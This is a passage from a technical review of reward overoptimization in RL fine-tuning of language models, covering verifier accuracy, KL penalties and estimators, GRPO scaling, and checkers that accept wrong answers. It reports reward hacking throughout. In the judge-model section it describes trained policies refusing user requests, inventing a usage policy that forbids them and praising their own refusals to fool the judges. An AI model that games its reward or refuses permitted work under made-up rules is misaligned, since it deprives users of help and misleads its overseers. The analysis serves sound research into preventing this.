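Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, are more optimistic about rubric rewards. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using up to twelve verifiers and no effective KL penalty. Three frontier models again applied the rubrics to produce the gold reward. The paper compares each policy's final gold score with its verifier's accuracy, and this comparison doesn't show how gold reward changes with KL distance or training steps.

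A verifier's accuracy predicted the trained policy's final score poorly. Plesner and colleagues measured accuracy with F₁, which reaches 1 when a verifier credits exactly the criteria that the gold judge credits. On the medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.46 when trained with Grok 4.20 as the verifier and 0.45 with the much cheaper Gemma 4 26B. It scored only 0.37 with gpt-oss-20b, which had a higher F₁ than Grok. Averaged over all tests, Gemma 4 26B came within one point out of 100 of the best verifier, and grading with it cost about 99% less than grading with the gold judges.

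These results make the falling curves less worrying but don't contradict them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, stopping the weaker verifier's run at its peak would have left it only 2.3 points behind the stronger one on HealthBench. Plesner and colleagues also found average gaps of one to three points between their cheap verifiers and the best ones. However, some runs did much worse than these averages. A verifier with an F₁ of 0.54 left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. The 8-billion-parameter policy collapsed when an untrained copy of itself served as the verifier, even though that copy had an F₁ of about 0.76 on the harder medical questions, the same as Gemma 4 26B.

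F₁ reflects a verifier's mistakes but doesn't show whether a policy can learn to cause them. It is also measured on a fixed set of responses, and the policy's own responses become less like those as it trains. Plesner and colleagues' gold judges used the same rubrics as the verifiers, so the judges' scores can't reveal a loss of quality that the rubrics don't cover.

Reasoning problems with known answers avoid this last difficulty, because benchmark accuracy can serve as the gold reward. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph problems, and tracked benchmark accuracy by training step. They replaced some of the correct answers in the answer key with the wrong answer that the model gave most often.

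When up to 30% of the answers in the key were wrong, most models did nearly as well as with a fully correct key. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse once half the answers were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising the key.

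This tolerance fits the earlier argument that independent noise slows the rise of gold reward without reversing it. An error in the answer key rewards one particular mistake on one training problem. Learning that mistake doesn't help the policy earn reward on other problems, whereas correct reasoning helps wherever the key is right.

Rahman and colleagues also tested rewards computed from the policy's own answers or its confidence in them. Under majority voting, an answer earns reward if it matches the most common answer among the policy's samples, so a policy can score perfectly by always giving the same answer. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on science problems improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output. Rewarding the model's confidence in its own answers led to collapse in every setting they tested. Only the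 Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved under majority voting.

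## Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

A developer who expects gold reward to fall late in training can end the run early or add a KL penalty to keep the policy closer to the initial policy. If the penalty also raised gold reward at a given KL distance, the policy could reach a higher peak than it could with early stopping alone. Gao and colleagues looked for such an improvement and didn't find one.

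### The 2022 penalty experiment

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" repeated PPO training with several KL coefficients, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The curves of gold reward against KL distance overlapped for the different coefficients, so a policy's gold reward depended on its KL distance and not on the coefficient used to train it.

λ did change how far the policy moved from the initial policy. With strong penalties, KL distance levelled off during training, and gold reward levelled off with it. A penalised run therefore followed the same gold curve as an unpenalised run but stopped advancing partway along it. A developer could have obtained the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at that KL distance.

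At a given KL distance, training with a KL penalty gave a higher proxy reward than training without one, but the same gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two rewards, Gao and colleagues set the penalty coefficient λ to zero in all their other experiments. A developer sees proxy reward and KL distance during training but not gold reward, so the penalised policy could look better than the unpenalised one even though its gold reward is no higher.

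Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They also point out that PPO restrains the policy even without a KL penalty (λ = 0). Its objective discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which makes the distance from the initial policy grow much more slowly. The experiment therefore compares PPO's own restraint with that restraint plus a KL penalty. They say they don't know why PPO's indirect restraint seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

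The paper nevertheless relies on the equivalence when it proposes an explanation for why policy size matters so little. It applies a theoretical result about runs with different KL penalties to unpenalised runs at different KL distances, on the grounds that the two are equivalent in its setting.

### Questions from readers

The paper's first author posted a summary of it on a forum as leogao, and readers questioned the penalty result in the comments. One asked whether anybody had quantified the equivalence or just judged it from the plot. The authors replied that they had only observed the gold curves overlapping, and that they were less confident in this result than in the paper's others because they had seen it change with hyperparameters.

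The same reader asked how far a policy trained with a KL penalty is from one trained without it and stopped at the same KL distance from the initial policy. Two policies can both be 10 nats from the initial policy and still be far from each other, much as two towns can both be 10 miles from a third. The authors did not have a measurement of the distance between the penalised and unpenalised policies available.

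Another reader pointed out that training with a penalty earns a different proxy reward than stopping early at the same KL distance, so the two methods must produce different policies, even though their gold rewards are equal. The reader also argued that the gold rewards can't stay equal if the proxy is good enough. With a perfect proxy, proxy reward and gold reward are the same, so a penalty that raises proxy reward at a given KL distance must raise gold reward too.

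An author replied that he had no great answer, but offered a guess. Runs with a higher penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL distance, and "those extra steps do something weird." The higher proxy reward might come only from exploiting the reward model more during those steps. If so, the gain would disappear as reward models improved, and the penalty would not help with the reader's perfect proxy.

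For very accurate proxies, the reader expects that a KL penalty would start to improve gold reward, while the author guesses that the penalty would stop improving proxy reward. Repeating the experiment with a larger proxy trained on more comparisons could distinguish these views, but the exchange contains no such data.

When asked about the hyperparameters, the author said that the team had not seen the equivalence under some other settings, although they had also seen it in other environments. The author didn't identify those settings or say whether the penalty helped or hurt under them.

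### Why the gold curves should overlap

An idealised model of training predicts the overlap. The derivation here is a fresh calculation and does not come from Gao and colleagues' paper.

Suppose the policy is a table with a separately adjustable probability for every response, and training follows the natural gradient. At each moment, the natural gradient is the direction that improves the objective fastest for a given small KL distance from the current policy. Without a penalty, the log-probability of each response then changes at a rate equal to its advantage:

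d/dt log π(y|x) = r(x, y) − average reward of the current policy

The average is the same for every response, so it only keeps the probabilities summing to one. After training for a time t, the policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(t × r(x, y))

This is the tilted policy for a KL coefficient of 1/t. A training run with no KL penalty therefore passes through the optimal policy for every penalty strength, from strongest to weakest.

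Now add a penalty. Write g for log(π/π₀), the amount by which training has raised a response's log-probability. The penalty subtracts λg from the reward of the response, so

dg/dt = r − λg + c

where c is the same for all responses. Starting from g = 0, the solution is g = s × r plus a constant, where s starts at zero and grows at the rate 1 − λs. That gives

s = (1 − exp(−λt))/λ

and the policy at time t is proportional to π₀ × exp(s × r). This is the same family of policies as before, with s in place of t. The penalised run is therefore always at a point that the unpenalised run passed at time s. As t grows, s approaches 1/λ, and the policy approaches the tilted policy for λ.

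For λ = 0.1, the limit is s = 10. The table compares how long the two runs take to reach the same policy.

| s | Time without a penalty | Time with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 23.0 |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | 46.1 |
| 10 | 10 | never quite reached |

KL distance, proxy reward and gold reward all depend on s alone, so if we plot any one of them against another, every λ gives the same curve. The penalty slows the policy and eventually stops it, but doesn't change the path it follows. This holds however gold reward varies with s, because we used only the fact that it depends on s alone.

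The model also fits how KL distance changes during training. If the proxy reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the KL distance is σ²s²/2. Without a penalty, s equals t, so KL distance grows with the square of training time, as Gao and colleagues observed with PPO. With a penalty, it levels off at σ²/(2λ²), so halving λ should multiply the final KL distance by four. For the summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues, the factor was five, close to this prediction.

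### Why the proxy curves differ

The same model predicts that the proxy curves overlap, because two runs at the same point on the same route have the same policy and therefore the same proxy reward. The curves did not overlap, so real training must leave the route that the model describes.

A KL penalty could do more than stop training early, because training can change the policy in ways that add KL distance without adding proxy reward. A neural network has no separate setting for each response, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. PPO also works from a limited sample of responses and does not follow the natural gradient exactly, and either of these can have the same effect.

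Once a run has left the route, a penalty tends to raise proxy reward at a given KL distance. The tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of all policies at the same KL distance, because any policy with more would also score higher on the penalised objective, which the tilted policy maximises. A penalised run ends at the tilted policy if it converges, so any movement off the route is corrected along the way, while an unpenalised run has no such correction. This explains why proxy reward tends to be higher with a penalty, but not how the penalty affects gold reward, because the tilted policy is optimal only for the proxy.

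The earlier three-type example, in which rare but bad exploits get the highest proxy reward, shows how the corrections can increase proxy reward at the expense of gold reward. We can treat each type as a single response and replace the natural gradient with ordinary gradient ascent on a table of scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Each response's score then changes at a rate equal to its advantage times its current probability. The policy learns slowly about exploits because it rarely produces them.

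Consider an unpenalised run stopped at about 2 nats and a penalised run that converges at the same distance, which requires λ ≈ 0.283:

| | No penalty, stopped | Penalty, converged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 5% | 16% |
| Good answers | 95% | 62% |
| Exploits | under 0.1% | 21% |
| Proxy reward | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Gold reward | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Almost all of the unpenalised run's 2 nats come from replacing ordinary answers with good ones, and the run stops before the policy has learned about exploits. The penalised run starts out the same way. It seems to settle at about 1.3 nats with a gold reward of 0.79, where the penalty balances the benefit of more good answers. But exploits are still far rarer than at the optimum of the penalised objective, so their share rises slowly over a much longer period until the policy reaches the tilted policy, in which one response in five is an exploit.

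This fits the author's guess that the extra steps are to blame, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in this example the penalty lowers gold reward at a given KL distance, whereas Gao and colleagues saw no change. In a real run, the penalty may also prevent useless changes that add KL distance, which would raise gold reward at a given distance. The gold curves could overlap because this benefit and the harm roughly cancel out. That would help explain why the result changes with hyperparameters, since they affect how far a run strays and how quickly it finds rare exploits.

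### A penalty sweep with a judge model

Liu and colleagues tested KL penalties on the judge-model runs in which gold reward rose and then fell. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against their 14-billion-parameter judge, which scores responses without reasoning first. They compared no penalty with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All the policies showed similar reward hacking under the gold judge, and Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the 2022 result.

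The agreement is only loose. Liu and colleagues looked at gold scores over the course of training, not at each KL distance, so their sweep doesn't show whether the gold curves overlap. Strong penalties in the 2022 experiment at least stopped the policy from moving further, but even the largest coefficient in this sweep didn't stop it before the gold score fell. The penalties therefore did less than stopping training at the right time would have.

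The coefficients may have been too small. How strongly a given λ restrains a policy depends on the scale of the rewards, and a sweep that ends at 0.1 can't rule out a benefit at 0.5. A large enough coefficient would prevent reward hacking by keeping the policy almost identical to the initial one, but it would also prevent improvement.

The sweep also covered only a judge that doesn't reason. With some of the paper's reasoning judges, policies learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbids it and praise their own refusal. The sweep didn't test whether a KL penalty would have kept a policy from discovering this trick, and gold scores couldn't have shown whether it did, because the trick fooled the gold judge too.

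### A method that does raise the peak

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that changes to policy training can improve the gold curve even if a penalty leaves it unchanged. Ono and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and changed how much each response counts in the policy update.

Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. If the reward model wrongly places a bad response above the group average, training reinforces it. Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign of the advantage. The answer is

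Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h is the list of numbers that the reward model passes to its final layer for this response, and h̄ is the average of these lists over the group. Δ is small when the response is close to average in reward, or when it looks very different from the rest of its group. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold set from the current batch. Responses with a large Δ keep nearly their full influence. Those with a Δ just above ε lose most of it, and those below ε push the policy the opposite way.

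Ono and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a proxy reward model of the same size and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the gold model scores the policy's summary above a human-written one. Both methods used λ = 0.01.

| Method | Best win rate during training | Win rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
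| Before reinforcement learning | – | 15.7% |
| Dr.GRPO | 55.8% | 21.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 62.1% | 60.0% |

Dr.GRPO's gold reward peaked at around 100 nats and then collapsed, despite the KL penalty. Stopping the run at that peak would have given a win rate of about 56%, but would have required access to the gold reward. SignCert-PO finished with a higher win rate without early stopping. It also reached comparable or better gold reward at a much smaller KL distance, so it changed the gold–KL frontier.

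A stronger KL penalty had no such effect. Ono and colleagues tried six coefficients for Dr.GRPO, from 0 to 0.2, and found that larger ones kept the policy at low KL distances, where it had less room to improve. They describe the KL penalty as controlling how far the policy moves, and SignCert-PO as controlling the direction. The penalty applies equally to every departure from the initial policy, while SignCert-PO suppresses the updates that depend on doubtful judgements by the proxy reward model. During training, the proxy's agreement with the gold model on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the level expected by chance, under Dr.GRPO, but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO.

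The sweep also contains a result that fits poorly with the equivalence. Ono and colleagues chose 0.01 for Dr.GRPO because it gave the best final win rate, so none of the six coefficients ended training anywhere near the 56% that a perfectly timed stop would have achieved. In theory, some coefficient should make the policy settle at its peak. Ono and colleagues may have missed it because they tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1. If the final KL distance is inversely proportional to λ², that single step reduces it a hundredfold, and the policy might have settled near its peak with a coefficient in between.

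SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of λ = 0.001, gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO. With λ = 0.005 or 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr.GRPO at the same coefficient, and Ono and colleagues conclude that SignCert-PO and the KL penalty complement each other.

The improvement also varied a lot between models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the same task, SignCert-PO finished at 66.0%, slightly below Dr.GRPO's 66.9%. The large gain for the 1-billion-parameter policy seems to be real. A judge from an unrelated model family, which played no part in training, preferred SignCert-PO's summaries to the human ones 43.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for Dr.GRPO's.

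### Small penalties with several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* provides the best candidate for counter-evidence. It reports that a small KL penalty can prevent overoptimization without reducing performance. The penalty did this only when combined with an ensemble, a set of reward models that score the same response.

The experimenters trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds, so that the proxies would make somewhat different mistakes. They then combined the five scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest or by taking the average and subtracting a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores. Either way, a response that only one proxy overrates no longer earns a high reward. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and in the main experiments each proxy had 44 million. In some runs the experimenters also reversed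 a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

Without a KL penalty, both cautious methods reduced overoptimization under PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with λ = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, removing the fall in gold reward required a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times as large, which lowered performance significantly.

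When a policy is trained on an ensemble, a KL penalty that doesn't lower gold reward may still do no more than stop the run early. The ensemble changes the reward that the policy is trained on, and so changes the gold curve. If the ensemble already makes gold reward fall late and gradually, a weak penalty only has to stop the policy before the fall begins. Stopping the same run at its peak might work equally well. The experiments don't test this, because they compare gold reward after a fixed 3,000 steps and don't include the best checkpoint of an unpenalised ensemble run.

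The single-model runs don't show that a penalty makes the gold curve worse either. A coefficient of 0.2 may have kept the policy well short of the KL distance where gold reward peaks, which would lower performance just as stopping training too soon would. With a single reward model, a coefficient of 0.01 gave the best final gold reward, even though it still allowed some overoptimization. This is consistent with the fitted curve, which is flat near its peak.

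This is hard to check against Gao and colleagues' KL distances because the ensemble experiments estimate KL distance differently, by averaging half the squared logarithm of the probability ratio. That estimate is accurate only when the two policies are close. For the earlier two-response prompt, where training raises one answer's probability from 50% to 90%, it gives 0.28 nats, while the exact value is 0.37.

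In both the ensemble experiments and SignCert-PO, gold reward is higher because the policy responds less to the reward model's mistakes. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy can move from the initial policy. Neither experiment shows a penalty improving the gold curve by itself.

### Settling and stopping

Even if early stopping and a KL penalty reach the same gold reward, exactly when training stops matters much less with the penalty, because it slows the policy's movement away from the initial policy. Without it, the policy keeps moving, so the developer has to know when to stop.

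In the idealised model, training for twice as long as intended quadruples the KL distance if there is no penalty. A run that was meant to end at peak gold reward then keeps only 61% of its gain, as calculated earlier. With a penalty, the KL distance reaches 90% of its final value by time 3/λ. If a developer planned to stop then but trained for twice as long, the KL distance would rise by only about another 10%.

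However, the developer has to choose λ before the run starts. An unpenalised run passes through every KL distance up to the point where it is stopped, so a developer who saves checkpoints can measure their quality afterwards and pick the best one. A penalised run reaches only the distances up to its resting point, and the developer has to train again to try another coefficient. A penalised run also needs more computation to reach a given distance. In the model, it takes about 2.6 times as long as an unpenalised run to get 90% of the way to the penalised run's limit in s, and 4.7 times as long to get 99% of the way.

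A penalty can also make a run look safer than it is. The policy may still be changing when KL distance has nearly levelled off, as the slow growth of exploits in the three-type example shows. If the coefficient is too small, the policy may pass its peak long before it settles. In Ono and colleagues' Dr.GRPO run, the win rate fell from 56% to 21% despite a penalty throughout. Saving and testing checkpoints would have helped that run as much as one with no penalty.

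## What does a KL coefficient mean for long answers and pass-or-fail rewards?

With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues ended 14 to 19 nats from their initial policies. The same coefficient could have a very different effect on a reasoning model. The coefficient λ multiplies a KL distance that grows with answer length, and training subtracts the result from a reward whose scale differs between setups. The effect also depends on how the training code estimates KL.

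### KL per token and per response

The KL distance of a whole response is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token, because log-ratios add up across tokens (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). A distance of 10 nats therefore averages 0.1 nats per token over a 100-token response and 0.001 over a 10,000-token response.

Suppose training shifts the policy by an average of 0.01 nats per token. The KL distance from the initial policy is then 0.48 nats over a 48-token summary and 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of thought. At λ = 0.05, the penalties are 0.024 and 5. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty on the chain of thought is five times the most the policy could gain. A coefficient that hardly restrains a summariser could therefore prevent a reasoning model from learning, unless training changes the model's predictions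 at only a few tokens.

Some training code logs the average KL per token and some logs the sum, so for responses averaging 10,000 tokens, a reading of 0.01 in one log can describe the same policy as 100 in another. Only the sum is comparable with the KL distances of Gao and colleagues. If the code subtracts λ times the per-token average from the reward, the coefficient on the response's KL distance is λ divided by the response's length in tokens, so for a 1,000-token response, λ = 0.1 has the effect of 0.0001.

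### Three ways to estimate KL

Training code estimates KL from the tokens that the policy samples. Let w be a token's probability under the initial policy divided by its probability under the trained policy. The three common estimators are

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

The earlier two-response prompt, where training raises A from 50% to 90%, shows how they differ if we treat each response as a single token:

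| Estimator | If the policy samples A | If it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

k1 and k3 both average to the exact KL divergence, while k2 is too low here. k3 has the further advantages that it is never negative and that it varies much less when the two policies are close. If training had raised A only to 60%, the standard deviation of a single estimate would be 0.199 with k1 and 0.005 with k3. At 90% this second advantage has disappeared, and the standard deviations are 0.66 and 0.67.

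### KL in the reward or in the loss

Training uses the gradient of the KL divergence, which describes how KL changes with the policy's weights. An estimator can have the right average value and still give the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos explain that changing the weights affects the average KL by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. Subtracting the KL estimate from the reward captures only the second effect, while adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it, as GRPO does, captures only the first.

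With k1, the first effect averages to zero because the probabilities sum to one. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss only adds noise. Putting k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single token, even though k2's value is inaccurate. Putting k3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does, gives the gradient of a different penalty, KL(π₀ ‖ π), with the two policies swapped.

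This reversed penalty has a different optimum from the tilted policy:

π(y|x) = λ π₀(y|x) / (c − r(x, y))

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the two optima are close at λ = 1, where the reversed penalty gives A 71% of the time and the ordinary one 73%. At λ = 0.1 the figures are 95% and over 99.99%. The reversed penalty grows without limit as the policy abandons a response that the initial policy often gave, so it never lets B become very rare.

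The reversed penalty also lowers the peak of the gold curve. In the three-type example with rare exploits, the highest gold reward at any λ is 0.15 with the reversed penalty and 0.41 with the tilted policy. At the reversed penalty's peak, more than four in five answers are still ordinary. These calculations treat a response as a single choice. For responses of many tokens, Tang and Munos show that using k3 in the loss doesn't give the gradient of any KL divergence between whole responses. Penalties applied token by token also leave out how an early token affects the KL of later ones.

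In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the options by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a checker. They used KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient of the response's KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero on average | often unstable |
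| k3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | biased | stable |

At λ = 0.05, the Qwen model trained with k1 in the reward scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics than the one trained with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. These results favour k1 in the reward, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends putting KL in the reward. But the checker compared answers with known solutions, so the experiments had no separate gold reward and can't show which placement better resists overoptimization.

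The choice between k3 in the loss and a correct gradient may matter less when the policy stays close to the initial policy. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with λ = 0.001 and found that the two gave similar rewards at each KL distance. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, which started out large. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Tang and Munos suspect that long reasoning runs could also move the policy far enough for the difference to matter, but they did not test this.

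A small change to the code can correct k3. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k3 by a ratio that always equals 1 but has a non-zero gradient, which supplies the missing second effect at each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) keeps k3's value and substitutes k2's gradient. That substitution is exact only if the responses come from the current policy. Large training systems often use responses from a slightly older version of the policy, and Shah and colleagues note that all four options in the table are then biased.

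### How GRPO rescales the coefficient

In its original form, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage A and averages the loss over the response's T tokens. The update for one response is therefore

(1/T) × sum over tokens of [A × gradient of log π − λ × gradient of KL]

The factor 1/T multiplies both the reward term and the KL term, so λ still weighs the reward against the KL summed over the whole response, even though the formula contains an average. But the factor gives each token of a long response less influence than each token of a short one. Training libraries handle this averaging differently, so *What Broke & Why* warns that the same recipe gives different numbers in TRL, veRL and Open-R1.

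GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation s of the rewards in its group, and this does change the balance between reward and KL. If the KL term is in the loss, the division applies only to the reward. Maximising reward/s − λ × KL is the same as maximising reward − λs × KL, so in units of the original reward the coefficient is λs. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate m, s is √(m(1 − m)). The effective coefficient is half of λ at a pass rate of 50% and about a tenth of λ at 99%, so the penalty weakens as the policy approaches a perfect score.

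Those figures assume a large group. A group of eight responses at a 99% pass rate usually contains no failures, and then only the KL term has an effect. If the group contains one failure, s is 0.33. Averaging over all groups of eight at this pass rate gives an effective coefficient of about 0.38λ, well above the 0.1λ for a large group.

Putting KL in the reward before the division avoids this rescaling, because the division then applies to both terms. But it creates another problem when every response in a group passes. The rewards then differ only in KL, and dividing by their standard deviation scales those differences up to a standard deviation of one, however small λ is. Variants that skip the division, such as Dr. GRPO, keep λ in the original units.

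Dividing by s does have the benefit that λ has the same effect even if every reward is multiplied by ten. Without the division, λ would have to be ten times as large.

### How much KL a pass requires

With a pass-or-fail reward, a policy needs only a limited KL distance from the initial policy to pass every time. Let p be the probability that the initial policy passes on a given prompt. The nearest policy that always passes is the initial policy with every failing response removed. Dymetman (2026) calls this the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Its KL distance is log(1/p), as it is for any procedure that samples until a response lands in a chosen set. If the initial policy solves a prompt once in a thousand attempts, the distance is 6.9 nats.

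The tilted policy approaches the filtered model as λ shrinks. Dymetman gives exact formulas for the steps in between. To reach a pass rate of μ, the coefficient must be

λ = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

and the KL distance is then

μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

The coefficient for a given target depends heavily on the initial pass rate:

| Initial pass rate | λ for a 90% pass rate | KL at 90% (nats) | KL at 100% (nats) |
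|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.110 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | infinite | 0 | 0.11 |

The prompts in a training set have different initial pass rates but share one coefficient. At λ = 0.228, a prompt with an initial pass rate of 10% reaches 90%, but one that starts at 0.1% reaches only 7.5%. Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating λ from that target and an estimate of the initial pass rate p, since the target has the same meaning for every model.

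The limit can also be used to estimate how much of a large KL distance was unnecessary for passing. If a policy is 100 nats from the initial policy on a prompt that the initial policy solved once in a thousand attempts, more than 90 of those nats were not needed to pass. Some may come from harmless changes of wording. The policy may also have settled on a single correct answer. If the initial policy gave that answer one time in a million, a policy that always gives it is 13.8 nats away and passes no more often than the filtered model does at 6.9 nats.

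Without a KL penalty, the objective scores these two policies equally, because both always pass. With a small penalty, the filtered model should score higher, since it is closer to the initial policy. Dymetman argues that a neural network may still end up with the single answer, because it can easily memorise one answer but may be unable to remove every wrong answer while keeping the right ones in their original proportions. When λ is small enough, even a slight advantage in pass rate outweighs the difference in KL.

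He demonstrated this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, and about 35% of the initial policy's sequences passed. In the trained policy, each token depended only on the one before it, so the last token could not depend directly on the first. At λ = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At λ = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

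The calculations in this example are exact, but the policy is deliberately restricted. Dymetman predicts collapse in language models qualitatively but doesn't prove it. He also found a policy of the same restricted kind that stays much closer to the filtered model, but it passes only 39% of the time. In this example, avoiding collapse that way meant giving up nearly all the improvement in pass rate. Collapse wouldn't lower a gold curve that measures the accuracy of single answers, but it would show up in the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

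### Why one prompt has no peak

A checker can also accept wrong answers. Suppose that on one prompt the initial policy gives accepted right answers with probability p and accepted wrong answers with probability q, and that the checker rejects everything else. All accepted answers earn the same reward, so the tilted policy keeps the ratio of p to q the same at every λ. If the checker never rejects a right answer, gold accuracy is

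pass rate × p/(p + q)

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, accuracy rises from 20% towards 80% as λ shrinks, without ever falling. In the three-type example, gold reward fell because the exploit had a higher proxy reward than a good answer. A pass-or-fail checker can't score a wrong answer above a right one that it accepts.

If the checker rejects some right answers, accuracy on a single prompt can fall as λ shrinks, but it never changes direction. Lowering λ moves probability from rejected answers to accepted ones without changing the proportion of right answers within either group. Accuracy therefore rises if that proportion is higher among the accepted answers and falls if it is lower.

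Average accuracy over prompts can still rise and then fall as λ decreases. In an invented example, half the prompts have a correct answer key and an initial accuracy of 20%. The other half have an incorrect key. The initial policy answers these correctly 50% of the time, but the checker rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one that the initial policy gives one time in a thousand. Average accuracy starts at 35% and peaks at 71% when λ is about 0.22, because accuracy on the first half improves long before the rare wrong answer becomes common on the second. As λ approaches zero, average accuracy falls to 50%.

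This kind of peak can occur only if the checker rejects right answers on some prompts. If it never does, accuracy rises on every prompt and therefore on average. Any fall must then come from training that leaves the path of tilted policies.

Pooling answers over prompts can also mislead. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) calculated that, in their setup, the share of all accepted answers that were wrong would rise by 0.057 along the path of tilted policies, even though the share stays constant on each prompt. Prompts with low pass rates had a larger share of wrong answers among those accepted, and their weight in the pool grew as their pass rates rose. Averaging the per-prompt shares avoids the problem.

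### Wrong answers shared across prompts

Training can leave the path because all prompts share the same weights. Li and colleagues studied this in a model small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. It had about 100,000 parameters and answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems with two-digit strings. The checker accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer for each problem. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others many problems shared the same one, but the checker always had the same number of errors.

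Suppose the checker accepts 97 as an answer to 7 × 8. Training raises the probability of 97 on that problem, and because the same weights produce all the answers, 97 may become more likely on other problems too. Where the checker rejects 97, training lowers its probability, which also reduces it on 7 × 8. Training on the other problems therefore counteracts a wrong answer that the checker accepts on only one problem, but not one that it accepts on every problem.

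In the main runs, which had no KL penalty, the initial policy's accuracy was 44%, and on average about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong. When each problem accepted its own wrong answer, training reduced the fraction of accepted answers that were wrong to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, that fraction ended at 16% and accuracy at 84.0%. To confirm that sharing a network across problems was responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem a separate copy. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference, and accuracy was 95.9% even when all of them did.

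This fits the tolerance for faulty answer keys that Rahman and colleagues found, since mistakes in a key usually differ from problem to problem. It also means that counting a checker's errors is a poor way to judge it. In another experiment, the checker accepted one wrong answer shared across problems and a separate wrong answer for each problem. Removing the shared answer gave 98.7% accuracy. Removing all the separate ones instead corrected just as many errors but gave 90.9%. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

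The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. With a shared wrong answer, the average proportion of wrong answers rose slightly in the main runs, but results varied widely and the proportion fell in five of the ten. At the higher learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Two-digit answers leave out most of what a reasoning model does. Li and colleagues also planted the wrong answers during earlier training instead of letting the policy discover them. Their main results compare the start and end of training, so they don't locate a peak on a gold–KL curve.

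A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the path of tilted policies, where right and wrong accepted answers keep the ratio they had in the initial policy. When each problem had its own wrong answer, raising the penalty coefficient λ from 0 to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty removed the resistance from other problems that had been suppressing the wrong answers. Restoring the initial ratio would limit accuracy to about 0.87 even if every answer passed. The penalty also kept the pass rate below 100%, and the rejected answers account for the remaining five percentage points of the loss. The same pull would help where training would otherwise amplify a wrong answer shared across problems.

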